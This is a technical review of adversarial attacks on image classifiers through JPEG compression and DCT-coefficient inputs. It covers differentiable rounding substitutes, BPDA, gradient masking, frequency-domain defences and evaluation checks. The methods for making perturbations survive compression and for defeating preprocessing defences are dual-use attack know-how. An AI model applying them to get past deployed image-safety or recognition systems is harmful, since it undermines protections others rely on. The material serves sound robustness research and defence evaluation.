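*JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) lists the usual JPEG quantization tables. The entries get smaller as quality rises. In the brightness table, the DC entry is 32 at quality 25, 16 at quality 50, and 8 at quality 75. Each entry is the rounding step for its coefficient, so with a step of 16, every coefficient between 24 and 40 becomes 32.

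| Original coefficient | Comes out as | After adding 5 | After adding 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 32 | 31 → 32 | 35 → 32 |
| 32 | 32 | 37 → 32 | 41 → 48 |
| 38 | 32 | 43 → 48 | 47 → 48 |

If coefficients are rounded to the nearest multiple of 16, adding 5 to a coefficient of 32 has no effect after rounding. Adding 5 to 38 takes it past the boundary at 40, so the rounded value rises by 16. Adding 9 to 32 also crosses that boundary, but adding 9 to 26 does not. If the coefficient is equally likely to start anywhere between 24 and 40, an increase of 5 crosses the boundary with probability 5/16, and an increase of 9 with probability 9/16. Each crossing raises the rounded value by 16, so the average change after rounding equals the original change.

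Most high-frequency coefficients lie near zero, and their rounding steps are large. At JPEG quality 50, the coefficient for the finest pattern in each block has a step of 99, so if it starts at zero, it must change by about 50 to round to anything else. If each pixel can change by up to 4 levels, an attacker can move that coefficient by at most 26. A limit of 8 levels allows a change of up to 53, but only if every pixel in the block changes by the full 8.

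A rounded value is constant between rounding boundaries and jumps at each boundary, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Backpropagation multiplies the coefficient gradient by this slope, so no gradient reaches the pixels. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) contrasts rounding with the ReLU, a common network function that also lacks a derivative at one point. The ReLU has a slope of 1 on one side of that point, so a nonzero gradient can pass through it there.

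### Substitutes for the missing slope

An attacker can replace rounding with a function that has a useful slope, either in the backward pass alone or in both passes. Shin and Song did it in both. With $u=c/q$, their function is

$$\mathrm{round}(u)+(u-\mathrm{round}(u))^3.$$

The straight-through estimator instead rounds exactly in the forward pass and uses a slope of 1 in the backward pass, as if rounding were the identity. *TAFIM* (2021), which adds perturbations to photographs to disrupt face-editing networks, tests a sine curve, $u-\sin(2\pi u)/2\pi$, and a hybrid that rounds exactly in the forward pass and uses the curve's slope in the backward pass. The table shows these methods applied to the step of 16.

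| Method | What 37 becomes | Slope at 32 | Slope at 37 | Largest forward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rounding | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cubic | 32.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Sine | 34.6 | 0 | 1.38 | 8 |
| Straight-through | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact forward, sine backward | 32 | 0 | 1.38 | 0 |

With the cubic, the forward pass is slightly wrong. Changing a coefficient of 32 by 5 shifts the output by 0.5, a shift that the real encoder removes. An optimiser can combine many such shifts into a perturbation that works only on the substitute. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) keeps exact rounding in the forward pass for a similar reason. A decoder trained on a smooth version might learn to invert it and recover information that rounding should remove.

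The cubic approximation to rounding also has zero slope at every multiple of the quantization step. If a photograph has already been compressed with JPEG at the same quality, nearly all its coefficients lie close to these multiples, so the first gradient is very weak. PGD restores the size of the update by taking the gradient's sign, but the few coefficients furthest from a multiple have an outsized influence on the update's direction.

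The straight-through estimator uses the correct rounded values in the forward pass but a wrong slope of 1 in the backward pass. That slope is right on average when starting points are evenly spread, as in the 5-in-16 calculation. It is badly wrong for a coefficient at zero with a step of 99, because a small change leaves the rounded value at zero.

In the estimator's backward pass, the division by $q$ cancels the multiplication by $q$, and the DCT and colour conversion cancel against their inverses. Unless the layer shrinks the colour channels or clips something, the backward pass through the encoder and decoder is the identity. The attacker therefore gets the pixel network's gradient at the compressed image, which contains no direct information about which frequencies the encoder removes. The method can still work because small steps add up. If the gradient keeps pointing towards an increase,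 steps of 3 take a coefficient from 32 to 35, 38 and 41, and the third step crosses the rounding boundary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the estimator as a successful attack on JPEG defences and notes that it suits JPEG because encoding and then decoding an image changes it little.

No replacement for rounding is best in every setting. In *TAFIM*'s comparison, the sine did best despite its large forward error, and the hybrid came close. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) chooses a Fourier series, which gets closer to true rounding as it gains terms. But a truncated series ripples, so the gradient can have the wrong sign. In the standard expansion, the slope at a whole number is −1 with an odd number of terms and 1 with an even number. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) put JPEG layers inside networks during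 ordinary training and reports that the cubic and straight-through versions hurt accuracy, while its own trainable soft quantiser improved it.

A substitute for JPEG can also go wrong in steps other than rounding the coefficients. At quality 10, the scaling rule turns a table entry of 99 into 495, but an 8-bit table entry cannot exceed 255. At quality 75, it turns 11 into 5.5, and the real encoder uses 6. In *Differentiable JPEG*, Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) found that earlier layers missed such details, including rounding the table to whole numbers and limiting the range of table entries and decoded pixels. Their layer came closer to the reference encoder than the best earlier one by 3.47 decibels on average and 9.51 at strong compression, which correspond to reductions in squared error by factors of about 2.2 and 8.9.

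A differentiable JPEG and a standard encoder may degrade images by different amounts at the same quality setting. In *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019), the differentiable JPEG at quality 50 degrades images about as much as the standard encoder at quality 80. Under the usual scaling, the quantization steps at 80 are only 0.4 times those at 50, so an attacker who used the same quality number for both would prepare for an encoder much gentler than the real one.

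### What the real encoder reveals

Shin and Song computed gradients through the cubic approximation to rounding but tested the finished images with TensorFlow's JPEG encoder and decoder. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures to attack a ResNet-50 that reads pixels, taking ten gradient-sign steps and changing each pixel value by at most 3 levels. The table gives the network's accuracy.

| Gradient computed through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
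|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| No JPEG | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four settings | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

The substitute's error hardly mattered at the JPEG quality it was built for, since the attack lowered accuracy to 0.6%. At quality 25, the same attack did no better than one that ignored JPEG, and with no JPEG at all it did much worse. A perturbation can fit one set of rounding boundaries so closely that it fails on another.

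The attack in the last row adds up gradients from all four settings, with more weight on those where the loss is still low. It works at every setting in the table, but Shin and Song tested only the qualities it was built on. With a limit of 7 levels and a chosen wrong label, it raised the success rate at quality 25 from 0.1% to 69.1%. They call this a 691-fold improvement, but that ratio is based on a single earlier success among 1,000 pictures.

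An attack can look ineffective because it uses a poor approximation of rounding or compression. Addad and colleagues built their own approximation of JPEG, but at quality 20 it raised their success in causing any wrong label only from 43.4% to 44.9%. They concluded that the approximation was not accurate enough. Such failures are one reason critics have accused many preprocessing defences of gradient masking, as *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts.

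Attackers have also looked for perturbations that survive a range of encoders. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025), in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, argue that researchers had tested differentiable JPEG too little and had not applied it to stronger attacks, which use constrained optimisation to search for a small perturbation. Their attack adds an adaptive search over compression and beat earlier JPEG-resistant attacks for the same amount of perturbation. A simpler approach is to avoid the frequencies with large quantisation steps. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) made single-step perturbations on a ResNet-18 and tested them on a ResNet-50 after compression. Removing the highest frequencies from the perturbations made them more successful.

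### MetaCloak-JPEG

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, April 2026) applied the straight-through estimator to protecting photographs. DreamBooth, a training method, can teach an image generator a person's face from four to eight pictures. People can add adversarial perturbations to their pictures before posting them so that this training fails, but social networks compress the pictures, which may remove the protection.

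Fardin and colleagues first measured the gradient at the image. It was exactly zero at every pixel through standard JPEG and nonzero at every pixel through their layer, with a length of about 10⁹ at quality 90, 10⁷ at quality 75 and 10⁴ at quality 50. This confirms that gradients pass through the layer to the image, but not that they are useful. Fardin and colleagues attribute the 100,000-fold fall to coarser quantisation, which is puzzling because the quantisation table entries cancel in the backward pass of the layer they describe, so larger steps cannot shrink the gradient there.

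They also measured how much of each coefficient's magnitude remains after encoding and decoding. At quality 50, 56.5% of high-frequency content survives overall, but only 15% to 20% survives in the highest-frequency corner of the block. The DC coefficient keeps about 95%. These figures describe frequency content in general, and a particular perturbation may retain more or less.

Fardin and colleagues report a survival score of 91.3% for their own perturbations, compared with about 35% for an unprotected baseline. To compute the score, they multiply the cosine of the angle between the perturbation before and after compression by the ratio of its lengths (capped at 1), then take the square root. Before the square root, the two values are 0.83 and about 0.12.

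The protection tests used four face pictures and limited changes to 8 levels per pixel. During the attack, about 70% of the transformations applied to each picture were meant to include the JPEG layer, and the lowest JPEG quality fell gradually from 95 to 50. The tests measured protection by the generator's denoising loss, which is its error in recovering a picture from noise. This loss was higher than under PhotoGuard, an earlier protection method, at all nine quality settings, by 0.125 on average.

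That comparison is weak evidence. The standard deviations are about as large as the average gain. The attack maximised the denoising loss directly over 200 steps, while PhotoGuard took 50 steps towards a different goal. The largest gain, 0.212, came at quality 100, where JPEG compresses the image very little, so the advantage may have little to do with JPEG. The results table also still contains a placeholder note about filling in the exact numbers.

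Fardin and colleagues did not train DreamBooth on the protected pictures, so they have not shown that the protection works. They also did not run the same attack with ordinary JPEG in place of the straight-through layer, which would have isolated the layer's contribution. They acknowledge both gaps. Shin and Song made perturbations survive JPEG by passing gradients through a differentiable version of it nine years before Fardin and colleagues claimed to be the first to do so.

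### When the attacker writes the coefficients

An attacker who supplies the JPEG file can change a coefficient only by whole multiples of its entry in the quantization table. If that entry is 16, for example, a coefficient of 32 can become 48 but not 37. If the system accepts any table, the attacker can choose one with smaller entries and make finer changes.

If the system decodes the file to pixels first, the decoder rounds and clips them. Rounding matters little here. It typically shifts each pixel by about 0.29 levels, which an orthonormal DCT turns into an error of about 0.29 in each coefficient. If someone encodes the picture again with a quantization step of 16, the nearest boundary is 8 away, so an error this small won't change the coefficient. With a step of 1, about one coefficient in twelve would change. Clipping can do much more damage if the attacker's coefficients push pixels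 far out of range.

In the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, Sielmann (2023) attacks the coefficients directly. A fixed decoder turns them into pixels, which the network reads. Sielmann leaves these pixels unrounded, so the gradient reaches the coefficients without a substitute for the rounding step. The attack takes ten gradient-sign steps and rounds the coefficients once, at the end.

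The amount each coefficient may change is proportional to its size, with separate weights for each frequency and for brightness and colour. With a relative limit of 0.1, a coefficient of 20 may change by up to 2. A coefficient of 0 is treated as 1, so it may change by only 0.1, which rounds back to 0.

Sielmann made the images on a ResNet and tested them on a DenseNet. The thesis compares attacks by how often they succeed at the same perceived distance, measured mainly with LPIPS, which compares two images through the responses of a trained network. The most efficient frequencies for attacks on brightness were:

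| DenseNet attacked | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | high | medium |
| Defended with JPEG at quality 50 | medium | medium |
| Adversarially trained | low | little difference |

Medium frequencies are a sensible compromise, because JPEG removes much of a high-frequency perturbation and changes to the lowest frequencies often leave visible 8×8 blocks. On ImageNet, compression at quality 50 was almost no defence against perturbations at medium or low frequencies. The result for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is less certain, because medium frequencies did best when Sielmann measured distance by colour difference or attacked the network directly.

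Changing only one colour channel barely affected the undefended CIFAR-10 network. Changing only brightness worked about as well as changing all the channels when judged by LPIPS, and better when judged by colour difference. *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (2020) found that the perturbations from ordinary pixel attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures were largest in the brightness channel. The colour conversion alone doesn't explain this, because independent random changes to red, green and blue produce changes of nearly equal size in all three converted channels.

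Sielmann also compared the brightness attack at medium frequencies with Shin and Song's combined attack. Against a network defended with JPEG, when the files were at quality 75 or 50, Shin and Song's attack did better at small distances and Sielmann's did better at larger ones. Sielmann's was clearly ahead on the undefended network, and it took 72 seconds for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 218 for Shin and Song's. The comparison may slightly disadvantage Shin and Song's attack, because it assumed an encoder that shrinks the colour channels, while the output files kept them at full size.

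Pixel attacks did better than coefficient attacks when the goal was the smallest perturbation that changes the label. On the undefended ResNet, the average LPIPS distance was 0.0057 for the best pixel attack and about 0.011 for the corresponding coefficient attack. Saving a CIFAR-10 picture at quality 100 adds about 0.005, which could explain most of that gap. Sielmann thinks compression can't explain all of the pixel attack's advantage, which also appeared when the images were tested on the undefended DenseNet.

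*Adversarial perturbations straight on JPEG coefficients* (Sielmann and Stelldinger, 2024) is a peer-reviewed conference version that includes the comparison with pixel attacks but not the search for the smallest perturbations. In both versions, all the attacked networks read pixels, so neither tests a model that reads coefficients.

### Saving the image as 8-bit values

A pixel attack computes pixel values as decimals, so its last step is to save the image with whole-number values, reload it and run the model again.

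Rounding to whole levels erases any change of less than half a level, because the original pixels were whole numbers too. Suppose an attack has an ℓ2 size of 0.5, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and spreads its change evenly over a 224×224 colour picture. Each of the 150,528 values then changes by a third of a level, and rounding restores the original picture exactly. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the same ℓ2 size changes each value by 2.3 levels and mostly survives.

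Code that converts decimals to whole numbers often truncates instead of rounding, which biases pixel values downward. If a pixel starts at 100, raising it to 100.9 has no effect after truncation, while lowering it to 99.9 produces 99. Shin and Song's models truncate their inputs. An attacker can avoid the bias by rounding before the conversion.

If rounding breaks an attack, the attacker can search over whether to round each pixel up or down. Both choices stay within the ℓ∞ limit if it is a whole number of levels. According to the gradient, the best choice is to round every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, but this doubles the typical rounding error from 0.29 levels to 0.58. It is usually better to round most pixels to the nearest value and choose the direction only where it matters most, as Carlini and Wagner did one pixel at a time.

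Sielmann describes a rule by Shi and colleagues that makes this choice for JPEG coefficients. If the nearest whole number lies in the direction the gradient favours, the attacker takes it. The remaining coefficients get a score of

$$\frac{|g|}{\big((f_+-f_-)\,q\big)^2},$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the distances to the whole numbers above and below. The attacker rounds the highest-scoring coefficients in the favoured direction and the rest to the nearest value. With equal gradients and steps, a coefficient at 2.45 scores 64 times as high as one at 2.1, because rounding it up adds so little extra error. When Sielmann added the rule to the coefficient attack, it helped slightly after a single gradient step and made no difference after ten, probably because the coefficients were already close to a local optimum.

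Searching one pixel at a time works much less well against a model behind JPEG quantisation than against a network that reads pixels, because changing one brightness value by one level moves each coefficient by at most 0.24. With a quantisation step of 16, that rarely takes a coefficient across a rounding boundary, so most single changes leave the model's input unchanged. The attacker can instead shift all 64 values in a block by one level, up or down to match the signs of one cosine pattern. This moves that pattern's coefficient by 6.6 to 8 and often takes it across a boundary.

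## Are models that read coefficients harder to attack?

Reading coefficients doesn't by itself make a model harder to attack. Let $f$ be any classifier that reads pixels and $T$ an orthonormal transform. Putting the inverse transform in front of $f$ gives a classifier that reads coefficients:

$$h(z)=f(T^{\mathsf T}z),\qquad\text{so}\qquad h(Tx)=f(T^{\mathsf T}Tx)=f(x).$$

The two classifiers produce the same output for every image, so they have the same adversarial examples and the same pixel gradients. For example, if a pixel model scores a pair of pixels by $a-b$, the equivalent coefficient model computes the same score as $\sqrt2\,c_2$. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 raises both scores by 0.2.

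Any difference in robustness must therefore come from training, discarded coefficients or the architecture. Training does not necessarily produce a difference. If a network's first layer multiplies the pixels by a weight matrix $W$, a first layer with weights $WT^{\mathsf T}$ produces the same output from the coefficients, and plain gradient descent keeps the two networks equivalent at every step. Adam does not, just as it does not keep pixel and coefficient attacks equivalent.

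Discarding coefficients makes a model immune to changes in the discarded patterns, but the attacker can still change the rest. The chip-layout detectors ignored over 99% of their coefficients, and a few rectangles still fooled them.

### Networks with a fixed DCT in front

Liao and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on this question. They replaced the first few layers of each of four standard convolutional networks with a fixed 8×8 DCT, which turns each block of a colour image into 192 coefficients. They trained the DCT networks and the originals on three datasets: ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes), CIFAR-10 and a set of flower photographs. They attacked each network with 100 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ limit on changes to pixel values. The table gives accuracy under attack for two of the settings.

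| Network | ImageNette, ε = 0.01: original | With DCT | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.003: original | With DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 21.0% | 33.8% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| ResNet18 | 14.4% | 31.4% | 60.8% | 62.7% |
| EfficientNet | 2.8% | 21.6% | 26.8% | 52.9% |
| DenseNet | 25.6% | 28.2% | 19.6% | 58.4% |

The DCT network did better under attack in all 24 comparisons across networks, datasets and limits, by 0.8 to 54.7 points. Accuracy on ordinary images differed by less than three points.

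These limits are small, however. On a scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 0.003 is about three quarters of a level, so an attacker who had to submit an 8-bit image could not change any pixel. A limit of 0.01 allows a change of two levels, while the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is eight.

The advantage mostly disappeared under coefficient limits. With a limit of 0.003, ten of the twelve DCT networks scored below 22%, and with a limit of 0.01 none scored above 5.6%. The originals scored at most 0.6%. Since the smaller coefficient limit allowed pixel changes of up to 0.122, these scores suggest that the DCT networks have many adversarial examples slightly further from the original image.

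### Attacks made on another network

Liao and colleagues also made adversarial images using VGG11 or its DCT version, and tested them on the other ImageNette networks. The table gives accuracy at a limit of 0.2, which is large enough to leave heavy visible noise.

| Network tested | Attack made on VGG11 | Attack made on VGG11 with DCT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 26.6% | 37.0% |
| ResNet18 with DCT | 49.0% | 58.8% |
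| EfficientNet | 39.0% | 59.0% |
| EfficientNet with DCT | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| DenseNet | 24.8% | 35.6% |
| DenseNet with DCT | 60.2% | 66.0% |

The DCT networks did better even when the attack came from another DCT network, so a mismatch between pixel and coefficient models can't be the whole explanation. Liao and colleagues say this held for every architecture, but in their results the original EfficientNet scored 72.8% and its DCT version 64.6% against attacks made on the DCT version of VGG11 at a limit of 0.1.

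Attacks on pixel networks transfer poorly to networks trained on DCT coefficients. One suggested reason is that DCT patterns and single pixels are nearly orthogonal directions, but that can't explain it on its own, since an attack on a pixel model transfers perfectly to the same model rewritten to read coefficients. The two networks must have learned to use different features of the image.

*Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries* reports a similar result for networks that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. Attacks made on networks that read the signal over time transferred poorly to networks that read its frequencies. For convolutional networks, reading frequencies improved accuracy under these attacks by more than 50%. This helps when the attacker doesn't know which kind of network the receiver uses, because an attacker who knew could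 make the attack on a frequency network instead.

### Where the difference comes from

The DCT networks have fewer layers than the originals, so the main comparison mixes the effect of the DCT with the effect of removing layers. Liao and colleagues separated the two with a ResNet18 whose first layer has 192 trainable 8×8 filters in place of the DCT's fixed ones. They also built versions that take some filters from the DCT and the rest from the trained layer.

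| First layer of ResNet18 | Ordinary images | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layers | 80.2% | 57.6% | 14.4% |
| 192 trained filters | 79.6% | 47.2% | 5.8% |
| DCT for the 3 lowest-frequency filters | 79.4% | 65.8% | 26.4% |
| DCT for the lowest quarter | 78.6% | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| DCT for the highest quarter | not given | 54.4% | 10.1% |
| DCT for all 192 | 80.8% | 67.2% | 31.2% |

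This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study. Removing layers doesn't explain the gain, because the network with trained filters was less robust than the original. The trained layer could have learned the DCT's filters exactly, since they have the same shape, but ordinary training produced less robust ones. Fixing three filters, which average each block in each colour channel, produced about four fifths of the gain at the larger limit.

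Liao and colleagues conclude that DCT networks are more robust because they rely more on low frequencies. When they reduced each block to its average colour, the DCT network classified 54.6% of images correctly, compared with 49.0% for the network with trained filters. When they removed the averages and kept everything else, the DCT network scored 25.8% and the network with trained filters scored 42.9%.

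The DCT network seems to rely on block averages, but the averages aren't safe from attack. On images altered by the attack and then reduced to block averages, its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 39.9%, while the other network's fell only from 49.0% to 45.2%. This would be expected if the attack changes whatever frequencies the network uses. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) likewise predicts that an attacker who searches the low frequencies will easily find errors there.

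The size of the filters' responses may also matter, because an orthonormal layer preserves the length of a perturbation, whereas a trained layer may amplify it. Response size can't be the only cause, because the low-frequency DCT filters helped much more than the high-frequency ones. The study doesn't include a fixed layer of random orthonormal filters, which would be a useful control.

Adversarial training nearly closed the gap. After Liao and colleagues trained both versions of ResNet18 on attacked ImageNette images with a limit of 0.03, both scored 72.2% at a limit of 0.003. The DCT version led by 65.4% to 63.4% at 0.01 and by 38.0% to 32.0% at 0.03. These percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images, and a six-point gap would then be only about two standard errors. Training mattered much more than input, since the original network with adversarial training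 scored twice as high at 0.01 as the DCT network without it.

### How thorough was the attack?

Liao and colleagues' results are evidence against a gross failure of the gradients. The DCT version of VGG11 kept 63.6% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.003, 33.8% at 0.01 and 0% at 0.1, so PGD defeats it completely once the limit is large enough. For the DCT version of ResNet18, a direct attack at 0.01 lowered accuracy to 31.4%, while attacks transferred from VGG11 at ten times that limit left it at 72.2%. If the gradients were useless, the transferred attacks should have lowered accuracy more than the direct one.

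The attack could still have missed some adversarial examples near the original images. Liao and colleagues used only one attack based on the networks' own gradients, PGD with a step size set by hand. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* warns that manually chosen step sizes can distort measured robustness, so it adds results from a DCT version of AutoAttack. But the networks it attacks read pixels, and there seem to be no published AutoAttack results for networks like Liao's. A stronger attack could therefore narrow the 17-point gap on ResNet18, which was measured only with PGD.

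### The argument from separated frequencies

Chaudhury and Yamasaki (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Learning in the Frequency Domain*, had already argued that the DCT helps. They proposed that some frequencies carry the meaning of an image and others carry adversarial features, so a network that receives the frequencies separately can learn to give less weight to the adversarial ones. They trained convolutional networks on DCT coefficients from several datasets and reported that these were significantly more robust to many kinds of adversarial noise than networks trained on colour or greyscale pixels. Their 2024 conference paper, *Adversarial robustness of convolutional models learned in the frequency domain*, reports the same for small perturbations of the colour pixels and for common spatial transformations. There they explain the result more cautiously, writing that frequency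 learning "may" separate the two kinds of feature.

A pixel network can also learn to ignore a frequency, because its first layer can compute any weighted sum of pixels that the DCT can. Separating the frequencies might still make this easier to learn, which would agree with Liao and colleagues' trained-filter result. The argument is weaker against an attacker who adapts, because which frequencies are adversarial depends on the model.

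### Networks with a trainable JPEG layer

*JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* also reports a gain in robustness. Its networks pass each image through a JPEG-like layer that computes DCT coefficients, rounds them softly using 128 trainable quantisation steps, and converts them back to pixels. On CIFAR-100, with perturbation limits of 1 to 4, the layer raised accuracy by up to 15 points under the fast gradient sign method and up to 6 points under PGD.

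The gain was smaller against the stronger attack, and even that attack took only five steps. The layer's soft rounding could also have weakened the gradients. It replaces a coefficient $z$ with a weighted average of the multiples of the step $q$, giving each multiple $iq$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\alpha(z-iq)^2}$. The slope of the result is $2\alpha$ times the variance of that weighted distribution. The CIFAR-100 networks use $\alpha=5$, which gives these slopes:

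| Quantisation step | Slope at a multiple of the step | Slope halfway between multiples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.0000002 | 10 |

With a step of 2 or more, coefficients near a multiple of the step contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and most of it comes from the few that are nearly halfway between two multiples. This may have affected the reported results, depending on the steps the networks learned. An attack could test this by keeping the soft rounding in the forward pass but giving it a slope of 1 in the backward pass.

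### How a transform stage can mask gradients

Gradient masking is a risk whenever a defence changes how the input reaches the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. Athalye and colleagues used better gradients to defeat six of the seven completely and one partially.

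A transform stage can cause masking by accident in at least four ways.

| Cause | What the attacker gets | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The transform is missing from the differentiable chain | No pixel gradient | Add the fixed transform layer |
| The chain includes real rounding | Zero at every pixel | Round in the forward pass only |
| The coefficients are badly scaled | A distorted gradient, or zero | Use the true transpose, and a loss that doesn't saturate |
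| A logarithm acts on coefficients near zero | Huge values from a few faint frequencies | Smooth the logarithm in the backward pass, or take smaller steps |

Bad scaling can produce a gradient of zero even when every derivative is correct. Coefficients from an unweighted DCT can be very large, and a network that reads them without rescaling may produce very large class scores. The usual cross-entropy loss converts these scores to probabilities. In single precision, once the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than about 100, its probability rounds to 1 and the others to 0, so the gradient of the loss is zero. An attacker can avoid this by using the difference between the two highest scores as the loss.

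One of the nine defences had a problem much like the logarithm's. It randomly switched off parts of the network, and its backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode. Athalye and colleagues had to fix this before their attack worked. They also averaged the gradient over ten random runs at each step, and accuracy then fell to 0% at a limit of 0.031.

### Replacing the backward pass

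Their remedy for operations without a useful derivative is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards, but in the backward pass replaces the troublesome operation with a similar, differentiable one. The straight-through estimator is the special case in which the replacement is the identity. For a model $h$ that reads rounded coefficients, it gives

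$$\nabla_xL\approx T^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_zL(h(z),y)\Big|_{z=\mathrm{round}(Tx)}.$$

Only the rounding needs a substitute gradient. The backward pass uses the transform's exact transpose, because treating the whole stage as the identity would use gradients for the coefficients as if they were gradients for the pixels.

The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. They also found it important to keep the real operation in the forward pass, because using the substitute in both directions was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

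Changing the input format can make a model seem harder to attack than it is, as Athalye and colleagues showed with thermometer encoding. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The network's designers attacked it with a method built for such inputs, and it kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's hard steps with ramps in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 1% at half that limit. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

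They also attacked JPEG compression and several other ways of cleaning an image before classification. For JPEG, they treated compression as the identity function in the backward pass. The strongest of these defences had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet in its designers' tests, and the new attacks reduced that accuracy to 0%.

### When rounding really does stop an attack

Heavier compression gave more protection against the same method. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *Feature Distillation* that accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures was 0% with JPEG at quality 75, 34% at quality 20 and 45% at quality 10. Quality 10 also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 78% to 61%. With their quantisation table, which uses smaller steps for the frequencies that vary most in natural images, accuracy was 60% under attack and 74% on ordinary pictures.

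These figures may overstate the protection, because the attack used the identity in the backward pass. A better approximation could lower the 60%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also describe a case where rounding does protect the model. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε levels, no coefficient of an 8×8 block moves by more than 8ε. Suppose the system rounds the original image's coefficients to multiples of $q$ before the attacker changes the pixels, and rounds them again afterwards. If $q$ is greater than 16ε, the second rounding returns every coefficient to its earlier value, apart from small errors in saving the pixels. No adversarial example exists within the limit, so the zero gradient isn't a result of masking.

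The guarantee requires steps above 32 for a limit of 2 levels. A limit of 8 requires steps above 128, which would erase most of the detail in a photograph. The guarantee fails if the attacker supplies the image before the first rounding. The 60% result comes from a version without that rounding, so it doesn't test the guarantee.

### Tests that expose false robustness

A researcher can look for gradient masking by raising the limit until the attack has to succeed. With pixels between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can score above 10% on ten equally common classes. If measured accuracy stays higher, the attack is failing. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the limit rises, so a plateau between two limits is a reason to check the gradient.

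Another test compares the white-box attack with attacks that don't use the model's gradients, such as query attacks, adversarial images made for another network, or random sampling. A white-box attacker can also use these methods, so the white-box attack should be at least as successful. Thermometer encoding failed this test before anyone had built a better attack. Adversarial images made for another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%. The chip-layout study had a milder failure, in which exhaustive search fooled Network B more often than the gradient-guided attack did.

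Athalye and colleagues also count it as a warning sign when a single-step attack does better than a repeated one. For random sampling, they suggest trying at least 100,000 points within the limit.

Running the saved image through the real system catches cases where the attack looks stronger than it is. If an image fools the differentiable copy of the system but not the real one, either the copy is inaccurate or the perturbation depends on details that the file format removes. The checks on the transform layer itself should come before any of these tests.

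Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list of warning signs as sufficient to rule out masking. They study defences that add random noise to a network, and argue that the list doesn't cover every form of masking. Athalye and colleagues had said the same when they published the list.

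### Current practice, and an attack on frequency-based routing

Evaluations now usually start with AutoAttack, which combines a query attack with gradient attacks that set their own step sizes. Kouni and colleagues still used it as a baseline in September 2026. AutoAttack still needs a correct backward pass. If the code contains real rounding, the gradient attacks also receive zero gradients, and only the query attack can make progress.

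A standard collection of attacks also can't cover every defence, so Athalye and colleagues call for an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. They recommend running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either one but 0% against an attacker who can try both. For a model that reads coefficients, the set could include some attacks with pixel limits and others with DCT limits, since Awasthi and colleagues found that protection against one kind gave little protection against the other.

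Stronger attacks have sharply reduced the accuracy of some frequency-based defences. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) tested two earlier defences with 100 steps of AutoPGD, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, at a limit of 8 levels. FACE, which compresses frequency bands before classification, scored 93.4% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under attack with a ResNet-34. DAT, which trains on images with altered Fourier amplitudes, scored 0.2% under attack with the same network but 33.5% with a small transformer hybrid. Both defences feed pixels to the network, so these results don't establish how well a network like Liao's would resist the attack.

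Xie and colleagues designed TaFD, a defence, to resist several kinds of attack at once, including colour changes. A small classifier predicts which of six groups of attacks may have produced an image. The network then splits its internal features by frequency and passes them through filters trained for that group. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, TaFD's average accuracy over seven attacks was 31.9%, compared with 25.6% for the best alternatives.

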